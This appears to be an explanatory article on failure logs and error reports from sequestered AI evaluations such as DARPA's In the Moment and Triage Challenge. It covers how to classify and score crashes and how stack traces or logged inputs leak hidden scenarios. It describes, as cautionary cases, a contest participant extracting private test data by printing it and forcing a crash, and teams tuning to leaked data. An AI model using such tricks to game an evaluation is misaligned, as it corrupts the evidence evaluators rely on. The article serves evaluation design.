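# Error reports and failure logs after sequestered AI evaluation runs

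## Sequestered evaluation runs and the records they leave

A sequestered evaluation tests an AI system on cases hidden from its builders. The builders submit a working system, and the evaluators run it on the cases, score its answers and decide what to send back. Each hidden case is called a sequestered scenario, and it stays with the evaluators until they retire it, for instance by publishing it or handing it out for practice.

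Evaluators hide scenarios because a team that knows the test will build for it, often without meaning to. When a developer reads a failed case and repairs the behaviour, the next score goes up, but nobody can tell whether the system got better at the task or only at that case. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), which describes AI agents that run experiments on training data for language models, requires held-out examples, responses and scores to go into a separate record that the agents may not use to pick a model or plan further work. If a held-out result guides a revision, it becomes feedback, and the revised system needs a fresh held-out test. By the same logic, a crash message that guides a repair is feedback from the hidden test, even if the fault had nothing to do with the skill under test.

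### The In the Moment programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, runs a research programme called In the Moment on decisions where trusted experts disagree. Its first test case is military triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA hypothesises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that people will be more willing to hand such decisions to an algorithm if its makers can align it with a particular human.

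In DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a scenario specifies the conditions of an environment and one or more situations in it. A probe is a point in a scenario where the system must make a decision that counts toward its score. Most probes are forced choices among a few options, and the call allows at most hundreds of questions across all of a domain's scenarios.

*ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft, and the decision-maker must choose whom to treat first. A baseline algorithm chose the thief because of the injuries. An algorithm instructed to give moral desert a high weight chose the other person.

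Experts could defend either answer to a probe, so DARPA grades an algorithm by how closely its answers match those of trusted humans, not by how many are correct. The humans answer the same probes, and software turns their answers into a distribution over attributes such as tolerance for risk. An alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, then measures how well the algorithm's answers fit that distribution. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the idea comes from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the spread of outlines that experts draw.

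Competence still matters, because the algorithms must work from documents that the evaluators supply, such as a handbook on combat casualty care. But in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), treats trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision. Turek says that AI researchers often base trust on technical measures such as error rate, whereas the programme focuses on human characteristics such as values and risk tolerance.

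The evaluators test that kind of trust directly. Under DARPA's plan, triage professionals compare decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human, without knowing which is which, and say which they would delegate to. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical staff, who preferred the aligned algorithm to the baseline in 85% of forced choices. That matches the second-phase target given in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*; the first-phase target was 60%. Trust ratings also rose with alignment, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22.

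DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the contractors. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research are the teams that build the algorithms, and CACI International designs and runs the evaluation. DARPA's call bars any contractor from doing both, to prevent a conflict of interest. Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology have a mixed role because they write scenarios and probes and also develop the alignment scores, which CACI tests. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses work on policy and ethics.

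An exposed scenario is hard to replace in a programme like this, because trusted humans must answer the new scenario's probes before anyone can compare a machine with them. DARPA expected the evaluators to have a small pool of such people, perhaps three to five.

### From submission to report

Kitware's *ALIGN System*, the public guide to that team's software, partly describes how a run works. A client program connects the algorithm to the evaluation server, which by default has a CACI address. At each step, the algorithm receives the current state of the scenario, the available actions and, if it is meant to imitate someone, an alignment target. It returns one action, sometimes with details such as where on the body to apply a treatment or which triage tag to attach.

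The client saves scores in training sessions but not when it runs an "eval" session against the evaluators' server. It also saves a log and a file of inputs and outputs by default, and the guide lists no such exception for these. Whoever runs the client in an eval session would therefore probably have a copy of at least part of the hidden scenarios, unless they changed the settings. The programme's policy on which logs go back to the teams is not public.

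A separate DARPA programme, the Triage Challenge, has published its procedure in much more detail. In its Data Competition, models read patient records and predict which life-saving interventions each patient will need. DARPA's *Interface Control Document Phase 3 Data Competition* (2025) describes the whole evaluation run.

The team marks one version of its code as the submission and cannot change its choice after the deadline. All submissions wait until the deadline, whereas in other programmes a submission may queue until a machine is free. Administrators then collect the code and build it into a container, a package holding a program and the software it needs, so that it can run on another machine. That machine has 16 virtual processors, 64 gigabytes of memory and one graphics processor. It has no network access, so the program cannot send patient data to its makers, and anything that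 leaves the machine has to go through the evaluators.

The harness is the evaluators' program that feeds scenarios to a submission, collects its answers and scores them. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplies it for this competition. The harness sends the container a segment of one patient's data and waits for an answer. If a valid answer arrives in time, the harness saves it, acknowledges it and sends the next segment. If no answer arrives before the time limit, the harness sends a time-out message, skips the rest of that patient's data and moves on to the next patient. It does the same after a malformed answer, except that the message then includes a free-text description of the error.

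DARPA's example of a malformed answer is a misspelled label. This is an interface mismatch, a failure caused by the submission and the harness using different fields, formats or timings. It can occur even when the model's medical prediction is excellent. Both kinds of message go to the container, which need not act on them, and the team sees them only if they appear in a log that leaves the sequestered environment.

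Once the run has covered all the patients, the evaluators compute the scores from the saved answers and the true outcomes, and the system produces a report for each team. For In the Moment, DARPA requires a fuller report, in which evaluators describe the strengths and weaknesses of each approach after both dry runs and final evaluations. One part of the call gives them 45 days to write it, and another gives them 30.

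### The records of a run

A run produces many records besides a score. Most of those below exist because programmers need them to find faults, and sharing practices vary between programmes.

| Record | What it holds | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit status | A number that a program leaves when it stops; zero usually means success | Evaluators; teams often get it as a word such as "failed" |
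| Elapsed time | How long the run, or each answer, took | Evaluators, and often teams |
| Printed output | Whatever text the program writes as it works | Evaluators; teams if the log goes back |
| Error output | Warnings and crash messages, in a separate stream | Evaluators; teams if the log goes back |
| Stack trace | The list of program calls active when an error occurred, usually ending in an error message | Evaluators; teams if the error output goes back |
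| Logged inputs | Copies of what the harness sent to the submission | Evaluators only |
| Trajectory | The step-by-step record of what an agent read, decided and did in a scenario | Evaluators; teams on public or retired scenarios |
| Replay file | A record from which someone can show or run a whole scenario again | Evaluators only, until they retire the scenario |
| Score | The result, for each probe or as a total | Evaluators in full; teams often only as a total |

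A failure report is anything the evaluators return to a team about a run that went wrong. It can be a single status word or a full log that contains most of the table.

Evaluators who keep good records can also use them to investigate many doubtful scores without involving the team. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method of checking scores using only the saved trajectory, the agent's output files and the task's grading code. The method reruns the grading code on the saved output without rerunning the agent. This was possible for 97 of 108 public tasks. The graders for the other 11 could not be rerun offline.

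The Data Competition gives teams a moderate amount of information. Each team receives a log of its own model's answers, with the time window, response time, predictions, and code numbers for the patient and segment. DARPA logs only valid, on-time answers, so a failure appears as a gap. The team can tell from the gap that something stopped, but not why.

To learn why its program failed, the team can have its container write its own log, which the evaluators deliver after the event. DARPA requires that this log contain no patient data and nothing derived from patient data. The team's programmers are responsible for meeting that condition, but they write the logging code before they know how their program will fail. This is awkward because a crash message can include the value that caused the crash.

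### A casualty with no pulse value

In an invented example of the difficulty, a team submits a triage agent that reads each casualty's pulse and compares it with a threshold. In one hidden scenario, a casualty record has no pulse value, so the comparison fails and the agent crashes. The stack trace ends with an error message about comparing a missing value with a number, and it gives the line of the team's code that reads the pulse.

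With that message, a programmer could repair the agent in minutes. Without it, the team knows only that something broke, somewhere in a large program that worked on every casualty the team had tried. The evaluators would be withholding help with a plain coding fault, and the run would yield little evidence about how the agent makes triage decisions. (Whether the crash should count against the agent is a separate matter.)

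But the team also learns from the same message that the hidden scenarios include a casualty with no pulse value. The team can guess that the casualty is dead, that a sensor failed, or that the evaluators removed the value on purpose, since DARPA asks In the Moment's evaluators to develop ways of removing or distorting information to test how algorithms respond. To fix the error, the programmer has to decide whether the agent should treat such a casualty first, treat them last, or go and check on them, and that may be the decision the probe was meant to score.

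The team does not have to cheat for this to happen. All it has to do is fix the bug.

How much the message reveals depends on what the team already knew. The Data Competition's public document warns that a casualty report may be missing altogether and that every field in it, including heart rate, is optional. A team in that competition should have planned for a missing value, so it would learn from the message only that the hidden set contains one. The same message reveals considerably more when the public description doesn't mention missing values.

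Evaluators have several ways to ease the conflict. They can hold a rehearsal run on public, synthetic or expendable scenarios to find faults before the sequestered run. They can return a redacted log, with the parts that could describe a scenario removed or replaced. They can look for the fault themselves and allow a rerun of the sequestered evaluation after the repair. The most restrictive arrangement is a run-only submission, in which the evaluators run the container and return none of its output. The team with the pulse fault might receive a low score and would have to work out from its own code what had gone wrong.

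## Deciding which failures make a result invalid

A low score on the pulse scenario could mean that the agent makes poor triage decisions, or only that it crashed. Evaluators have to decide whether the score is valid before they decide what to tell the team. A failure makes a result invalid when it comes from something they did not set out to measure, which depends on the claim they want to make. A crash is weak evidence about an agent's values, but it may be good evidence about whether the agent is ready for use.

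Failures fall into four kinds: evaluator faults, interface mismatches, resource limits (usually time or memory), and faults in the system under test. Evaluators can usually tell them apart using records that never leave their own machines. The checks work best in this order, because a fault in the evaluators' equipment can look like any of the other three:

1. Run a reference solution, or a submission that has worked before, on the same scenario and machine. If it fails too, suspect an evaluator fault.
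2. Compare the raw messages with the published format. If the submission gave an answer that the harness could not read or score, or could not read what the harness sent, there is an interface mismatch.
3. Compare the run's time, memory and disk use with the limits. If the run stopped at a limit, raise the limit and see whether the failure goes away.
4. Repeat the scenario. If the submission fails again at the same point, with valid input and resources to spare, the fault is probably in the system under test.

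The same symptom can have different causes. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language models manage four companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 calls to GPT-6 Luna produced no usable order. Luna's calls failed because Amar's program exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, and those failures disappeared once the program slowed down. DeepSeek's calls failed because the model ran out of the 4,000 tokens (word fragments) allowed for each answer. After Amar raised the limit to 12,000, seven calls still used all of it on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. Those seven failures seem to be due more to the model than to the limit.

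### Evaluator faults

Broken scenarios, wrong answer keys, crashed servers and bugs in the grading code are evaluator faults. They tend to affect several submissions at the same point. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators who see a 0% pass rate across many trials to suspect the task or the grader before the model.

A reference solution gives stronger evidence. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They found that 28 tasks needed repair, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. One task's grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned. Repairs, mainly to the grading code, raised pass rates on five tasks from at most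 15% to over 50%. Agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and their ranks by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same.

Evaluators in a programme like In the Moment could replay a trusted human's saved answers through the harness, since there is no correct solution to run. Those answers should align almost perfectly with that person's profile. If they don't, the scenario or the scoring is faulty.

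Some evaluator faults leave no error message. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rescored saved conversations from a customer-service benchmark with a newer version of its grading program. For four files, the program rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools the original run had used. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them as ordinary results.

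A score from a faulty scenario is not evidence about the system. Evaluators should repair the scenario or drop it for every team, including those that passed, so that all teams take the same test.

### Interface mismatches

In an interface mismatch, there is often an answer that the harness cannot use. The misspelled label in the Triage Challenge's Data Competition is a simple example. Liu found a less obvious one in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. On airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below an agent written for the benchmark. The benchmark grades a conversation only after it formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often signed off without triggering that ending. The harness therefore graded only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other agent, and recorded the rest as failures.

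When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed. Some of that gain is less impressive because many tasks only required the agent to leave the database unchanged, which it could do by taking no action. But on tasks that required a change, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

The original score measured how the agent said goodbye as well as how it handled reservations. If evaluators have saved the answers, they can often correct a mismatch like this by regrading, without running the agent again. Whether they should depends partly on how clear the published format was. A team that ignored a clear specification has a weaker case for regrading than a team that followed an ambiguous one, even though the score is equally poor evidence of skill in both cases.

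Mismatches are common when teams submit working software. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, studied a competition in which agents planned and carried out industrial maintenance tasks, some of them hidden. The server logged 300 submission attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 234 | 78.0% |
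| Failed conformance checks | 53 | 17.7% |
| Cancelled | 9 | 3.0% |
| Still in progress at the close | 4 | 1.3% |

The 53 failures came from violations of the packaging or workflow format. They produced no scores, so they could not distort an average, but each one used up part of a team's budget of 50 attempts. They may also have affected who got a score at all. Only 24 of the 149 registered teams obtained a valid score that the organisers could trace to a team, and 11 qualified for the final ranking. (Some of the others may never have submitted anything.)

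### Time and memory limits

A run that hits a limit usually leaves clear evidence, such as an elapsed time equal to the time limit or a container that the operating system stopped for using too much memory. It is harder to tell whether the system would have succeeded with more time or memory.

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. The rate fell to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no cap.

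The success rate did not measurably change up to the threefold allowance, because most of the runs that had crashed were not heading toward a correct solution anyway. Above that allowance, success rose faster than errors fell, because agents could install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, which made some tasks easier. The total gain was 6 percentage points.

Raising the limit a little therefore fixes the evaluation, but raising it too far changes what the evaluation measures. The threefold figure applies to one benchmark, but evaluators can find the figure for other benchmarks by raising the limit in steps. The experiment also gives evaluators reason not to assume that every crashed run would otherwise have succeeded.

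Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed trials on their repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, timed out. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own software, Codex, than with a basic agent called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed 32 times as long, so it was largely due to speed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists the same effect as a threat to credible evaluation, since small gains in efficiency turn into large differences in accuracy when time-outs interrupt the runs.

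Speed should count toward the score if the time limit comes from the system's intended use. A medic cannot wait an hour for a triage decision, so an agent that needs an hour has failed. If the evaluators chose the limit to keep a queue moving, the score describes how the system performed on their particular machine and schedule, and they should say so. In either case, the task has to be feasible within the limit. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired a resource limit, they gave the task at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the grading code had needed.

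### Faults in the system, and tests of robustness

In the remaining failures, the input follows the published format, other submissions handle the scenario, and the stack trace ends in the team's code. The team is responsible for these failures, so the score is still a valid measure of the submitted system. It may still be poor evidence about the method behind the system, as with the missing pulse value.

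Deciding whether a failure invalidates a result is harder when the evaluators are also testing robustness. If In the Moment's evaluators removed the pulse reading on purpose, the crash is a finding, but the agent's log would look exactly the same if a bug in the scenario file had removed it. The evaluators therefore need to list the distortions they intend before the run and check that the public format permits them. If the format specifies a pulse value for every casualty, a crash on a missing one mostly shows that the team relied on the documentation.

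A paired design gives clearer evidence. *AgentPerturb* (2026) matches each clean episode with disturbed versions, then measures how much an agent's performance falls relative to its own clean score. The harness makes up to three attempts after a rate-limit or time-out error, which keeps some ordinary outages from counting as fragility.

In the pulse example, the evaluators would run the casualty once with the reading and once without. If the agent crashes both times, the missing value is not the cause. If it crashes only without the reading, it is fragile. If it answers both times but changes its choice, the evaluators have learned how missing information affects its decisions, which is probably what they wanted to know. They can then report both the share of probes the agent completed and its alignment on those probes. A single figure would not distinguish an agent that makes poorly aligned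 decisions from one that makes none.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge shows how much a combined score can hide. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, finding and repairing security flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gap in scores to stability, even though the teams had already completed three unscored rounds.

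| Team | Final score | Stability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Produced nothing on any challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Stopped gaining after the third of seven phases, probably because a disk filled up |
| Theori | 210.7 | Stopped gaining after the fourth phase, probably for the same reason |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | None named |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Several, including a wrongly configured budget for language models |
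| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | A submission bug cost it most of its points for repairs |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | The main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered |

The disks probably filled because of a single project, the network analyser Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte. The teams set up their own cloud machines and none spent its full computing budget, so under the procedure above, poor disk management counts as a fault in the systems rather than a resource limit.

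Nobody can say exactly how many points teams lost to each failure, partly because they sent the organisers only selected records. A rough estimate is possible for the 42-b3yond-6ug bug. That team scored 70.1 points for demonstrating flaws, the second-highest total, but only 14.2 for repairing them. Four teams that scored less for demonstrating flaws scored between 54.3 and 101.6 for repairs. Without the bug, 42-b3yond-6ug would probably have scored at least 40 more points, enough to move it from sixth place to fifth.

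The final was a valid test of autonomous systems, because a user loses something real when a system stops on the third day, but it was a much weaker comparison of techniques for finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low score may reflect weak capability, an outage or a choice of strategy, and that the scores alone don't show which. They also tried standard techniques in the laboratory, one flaw at a time. A common search method found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a simple repair agent fixed 31. They judge that a system that had applied such techniques reliably in the final would have finished in the top three.

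### Scoring a missing answer

Once evaluators decide that a failure counts, or that they cannot repair it, they still need to choose how to score the missing answer. They can count it as wrong, leave it out or substitute a default.

TrojAI, an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests programs that detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model during training. Each test case is a whole trained model, and the detector returns the probability that the model contains a trojan. If an answer is missing, for instance because the computing time ran out, NIST enters a default probability of 0.5.

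The score is the average cross-entropy loss. For each model, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the truth, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 costs −ln(0.5), or 0.693, whether or not the model has a trojan. Take a detector with a mean loss of 0.20 on the models it finishes, which times out on 15% of them:

0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.693 = 0.274

Leaving out the missing answers would give an average log loss of 0.20. Counting each as a confident error, with a probability of only 0.01 on the truth, would give each of those models a loss of 4.605 and raise the average to 0.861. That is worse than the 0.693 a detector would get by always answering 0.5.

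The default of 0.5 is sensible here because a detector that had learned nothing about the model would output the same value. A team also gains nothing by crashing on purpose, since its program could have written 0.5 itself. But a slower detector with a loss of 0.20 on the cases it finishes now gets the same score as one that finishes every case with a loss of 0.274, and a buyer with more computing time would prefer the slower one. NIST suppresses the container's own output, but the log it gives the team lists which test cases received the default.

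NIST's *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan* sets a harsher rule, under which NIST rejects a whole submission if scoring it takes more than 30 minutes. This keeps substituted values out of the results but discards any partial evidence.

Decision agents are harder to score because they often have no neutral answer. In Amar's supply chain, the program treated a failed call as an order for zero units and also logged it as a broken rule. Zero is a valid order, so the failures made the companies' ordering look more erratic. Logging them as broken rules also made the models seem to break rules more often. Amar now records separately whether an agent made a decision. The same problem would arise in triage if the harness recorded a crash as a choice to treat nobody.

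Suppose a decision agent faces 40 probes. It crashes on 4 and completes 36, matching its target's choice on 27 of those. If the evaluators leave the crashes out, it scores 27/36, or 75%. If they count the crashes as mismatches, it scores 27/40, or 67.5%. If they give half a point for each crash, as if the agent had chosen at random between two options, it scores 29/40, or 72.5%.

These totals conceal where the crashes fell. Suppose also that 10 of the 40 probes concern moral desert, as in the scenario with the injured thief, and that all 4 crashes happened there. Two very different agents could then have the same totals:

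| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on completed moral-desert probes | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Matches on other probes | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Score with crashes left out | 75% | 75% |
| Score with crashes counted as mismatches | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Score with each type at its planned weight | 77.5% | 70.8% |

Leaving the crashes out reduces moral desert probes from a quarter of the test to a sixth. This helps Agent B, which does badly on them, and hurts Agent A. If Agent B had crashed on all ten of them, its score would have risen to 25/30, or 83%.

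Counting crashes as mismatches distorts the result in another way. Suppose the target always favours the more deserving casualty. Agent A did so every time it answered, but under this rule it gets 6 out of 10 for moral desert, barely better than chance. Based on an alignment score computed from those figures, the agent would seem to hardly care about moral desert, when the evidence suggests the opposite.

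The planned weights correct the balance between scenario types, but using them assumes that each agent would have done as well on the probes it lost as on similar ones it completed. That is doubtful, because whatever made those probes crash the agent may also have made them harder. It is safer to report the score as a range. The four lost probes could have added from zero to four matches, so the agent's true score on this test is between 67.5% and 77.5%.

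### How many failures a result can bear

With a range, evaluators can judge the whole result without deciding how to count every crash. A rival that completed all 40 probes and scored 60% is behind however the crashes are counted. A rival that scored 70% could be ahead or behind, and the evaluators should not rank the two until they have repaired the fault or found better evidence. The same arithmetic works for larger tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Each model's score on the full test could vary by 4.6 percentage points, depending on how the 23 missing problems are counted.

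Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A one-point shift from a few scattered crashes would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Repeating runs averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct a fault that affects one agent every time, as the grading fault on the airline tasks did.

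Official guidance leaves the decision to the evaluators. NIST published a first draft of its guidelines for automated tests of language models in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, builds on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises evaluators to keep full logs, read the transcripts of failed runs, sort the failures systematically and consider whether to rerun the affected parts, but it sets no number of failures that would void a result.

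Evaluators can at least publish the rule for missing answers before the run and the number of missing answers after it. Liu recommends printing the graded fraction beside every score, and a reader who had seen "51% graded" would have distrusted the airline result. Few evaluators seem to do anything like this. Liu cites an audit that found no reports of failed or skipped runs in 50 software repositories for agent research. The auditors also showed that changing only the reporting rule could reverse a ranking.

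## What stack traces, logged inputs and replay files reveal

The records evaluators use to trace a fault differ in how much of a scenario they would expose to the team. The table lists them from least to most revealing.

| Record | What a reader can reconstruct |
|---|---|
| Error type | The general kind of fault, such as a missing package or a missing value |
| Code location | How far the program got, and which part of its code was running |
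| Error message with embedded values | Field names, table sizes or the value that caused the crash |
| Printed inputs | Whatever the program had received and chose to print before it crashed |
| Trajectory | Everything the agent read, the options it had and the order of the probes |
| Replay file | The whole scenario, including parts the agent never reached |

The error type is often enough when the fault lies in the machine or the packaging. dmytromishkin (2024), in *Your submission failed for unknown reason?*, promised teams in an urban modelling competition the parts of their logs that would not reveal the test set, such as errors about missing packages or memory. (Even a memory error can suggest that a hidden input is larger than the public ones.)

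The team has the source code, so it can learn more from a code location than an outsider could. If the crash happened in a function that handles only children, the team knows that the scenario includes a child.

Error messages vary more in what they reveal. When a program tries to read a column that isn't there, the message usually repeats the name the program used, so the team learns only that the column is absent. But if the program rejects data, the message may list fields or values that the team has never seen.

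With a trajectory, a team can rebuild the scenario as a practice test, but only along the path its agent took. With a replay file, it can also rebuild the paths the agent didn't take. Kitware's *Building Medical Digital Twins with Pulse* includes a simulated casualty, a 33-year-old with a brain injury, whose record has a separate section for each length of time since the injury. Someone with the file can read every section, while a medic who arrives after 15 minutes sees only one.

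The order in the table is only a rough guide, because a few values can sometimes represent a whole scenario. Kitware's *Data generation utilities for In The Moment* describes software that turns a simulated patient's state into a written description and a set of probe questions. A team with similar software could probably reconstruct something close to the hidden text from a short printed record.

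### A marked-up crash log

In this invented log, the triage agent from the earlier example encounters the casualty whose record has no pulse value. The field names match those in Kitware's casualty record, where "avpu" is a scale of responsiveness and "spO2" is blood oxygen.

| Line | Text of the log | Use in the repair | What it reveals about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scenario 7 of 12, probe 3 of 6` | None | The size of the test and the length of this scenario |
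| 2 | `age=8, avpu=Unresponsive, heart_rate=None, spO2=81` | Shows the missing pulse, as lines 6 and 7 also do | An unresponsive child with low blood oxygen |
| 3 | `options: go to casualty now; wait for cover` | None | The decision that the evaluators score |
| 4 | `File "agent.py", line 212, in choose_action` | Shows which call led to the fault | The agent was choosing an action |
| 5 | `File "triage.py", line 88, in score_casualty` | Gives the place to repair | Nothing, if the function handles every casualty |
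| 6 | `if casualty["heart_rate"] < 40:` | Identifies the field | The fault involved the pulse |
| 7 | `TypeError: '<' not supported between instances of 'NoneType' and 'int'` | Shows that the value is missing | With line 6, that a casualty has no pulse value |

A programmer needs only lines 5 to 7. The team's own program printed lines 1 to 3, as debugging code usually does, and those lines contain most of the scenario.

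Line 3 is the most damaging. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a triage dataset in which cognitive scientists wrote each scenario to test one attribute, such as risk aversion, and labelled the choices as showing a high or low level of it. A reader who knows this design could guess from line 3 that the probe tests risk aversion, and which option counts as cautious. The team could then set the agent's answer without improving how it weighs risk anywhere else.

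### Missing columns in two medical challenges

Real logs from medical competitions also contain both useful and revealing lines. DREAM Challenges' *SEA-AD DREAM Challenge* (2025) asked teams to predict Alzheimer's pathology from gene activity in individual brain cells. Teams submitted containers through Synapse, a platform for sharing research data. Staff withheld the full logs but posted excerpts on request.

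A participant, Narsapuram, received an excerpt showing that the container had crashed when it tried to read nine columns missing from the hidden file. Five recorded how much of the tissue had stained for particular proteins, and the other four (Thal, Braak, CERAD and ADNC) grade the disease. Staff explained that the model depended on columns it was supposed to predict. A later submission failed on the four disease grades alone, so the team had apparently removed only the five tissue measures.

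The list of columns is interface information, because a program must match its input format to run. Here it was also information about the test, because the columns determine which clues a model can use. Without the disease grades, a model had to infer them from something else. The remaining columns included each donor's age, education and genetic risk, which made it possible to recognise a donor.

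When Wang asked why a container had produced no predictions, staff posted another excerpt, a stack trace from a tool that also prints the program's variables. It showed the size of the hidden dataset (542,673 cells and 36,601 genes), all 19 columns that described the cells and donors, and some donors' actual values. Two donors had died at 96 and 97, each with 14 years of education, and the trace gave the interval between each death and the preservation of the tissue. The last line showed that the program had failed because it had three features where it expected nine.

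A thread started by Karthik records that, before the test, an organiser had left open whether the hidden data would come from the same donors as the training data. After the results, Karthik opened a thread about data leakage, where an organiser confirmed that each hidden set came from 43 of the 84 training donors. A team could therefore have searched the training file for a donor with the same age, education and interval as a 96-year-old in the hidden data and, if only one matched, read off the disease grades.

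The organisers should have given every team the column list beforehand. Nobody could write a working program without it, and the task already implied that the disease grades would be missing. Instead, an organiser had said that the hidden file would have the same format and the same measures of pathology as the training file, which a team could reasonably take to mean that the pathology columns would be there. Teams whose programs crashed and who asked why ended up with a more accurate description of the input than teams that didn't. The same argument doesn't apply to the donors' values, which no program needed in advance.

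Error messages can also be misleading. When Narsapuram's program later crashed again, it produced a list of features that began with the proportions of various cell types. Narsapuram asked whether the hidden data lacked those columns. An organiser instead traced the fault to the way the program labelled genes, and noted that the training data used the same labels as the hidden data. The team could therefore have found the fault without learning anything about the test.

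The other challenge, Global Genes' *Xcelerate RARE*, ran in 2023. One of its tasks was to predict which of 16 rare conditions a patient had, using records from 1,504 patients. Two submissions by Deng failed because the program could not find a column called "Participant_ID", a name that came from Deng's own code. A third failed because some columns had the wrong data type, and the error message listed 11 fields from the hidden data. The fields came from a survey about a participant's death and included the age and date of death and whether there had been an autopsy. The existence of such a survey is a possible clue for someone predicting a disease.

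Deng may already have known this, because the organisers had published synthetic data that mimicked the hidden format. But their guide to the fields was incomplete, as staff acknowledged when Deng asked about it. They were more thorough when they added a folder to the input, announcing the change and releasing a new version of the example program in a thread begun by Kim. This is the right way to handle any information a program needs to run. DARPA (2026) similarly promises to give Triage Challenge teams training data in the same form as the evaluation data.

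Evaluators who test robustness can't publish every detail, but they can state that any field may be missing without saying which ones, as the Data Competition's public document does.

A published format also makes it easier to catch the evaluators' own mistakes. In *Columns missing in the test dataset?*, a participant in a competition using clinical-trial data suspected that the real test set lacked columns present in the sample. An organiser confirmed that the evaluation had used an older version of the data, then replaced it and recalculated the scores. If participants had not known which columns to expect, they might have spent days looking for a bug in their own code.

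### Private buildings in the CityLearn Challenge

Nobody in the Synapse cases appears to have tried to obtain hidden data, but the 2022 CityLearn Challenge, on the competition platform AIcrowd, shows how easily a team can extract it on purpose.

*The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that asked teams to write programs that charge and discharge home batteries to reduce electricity costs and carbon emissions. The contest used a simulation of 17 real houses in Fontana, California. Teams received data on five of them. The organisers used another five as a hidden validation set from 15 August, and kept the last seven as a hidden test set for the final phase. A file called a schema set up each simulation, and other files held a year of hourly readings. Weather, electricity prices and carbon intensity were the same for every set, so only the data files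 for individual houses differed.

About a month into the second phase, a participant pointed out that a submission could print the data it received and then cause an error. AIcrowd would then return the failed run's log, including the private buildings' schema. The organisers described the problem in *Removal of logs from Phase 2 runs* and switched off logs for private runs, but kept them for a separate rendering run. They wrote that extracting private data was against the spirit of the competition and that they hoped nobody had done it.

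The lack of logs also made debugging harder for honest teams. In the same thread, a participant whose models worked locally but failed on the private run asked how to debug them without logs. A staff member had to look up the log and post it.

Switching off the logs could not remove the data that teams had already copied. In *Concern about the Competition of NeurIPS 2022 CityLearn Challenge*, a rival team warned that anyone who fitted a program to the logged data could improve their score significantly. The team asked the organisers to forbid this and to require winners to release their training code. Another participant replied that the rules already required winners to publish reproducible code.

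One participant later told the organisers that some of their submissions had used data from the second phase, and pointed out that the rules had not explicitly forbidden it. The organisers disqualified those submissions, which caused a sudden drop in the public leaderboard, and said they would investigate whether other teams had done the same. In their announcement, *Regarding use of Phase 2 data*, they conceded that providing logs always carries this risk. According to Nweye and colleagues, the final code review also checked that teams had not trained on leaked data.

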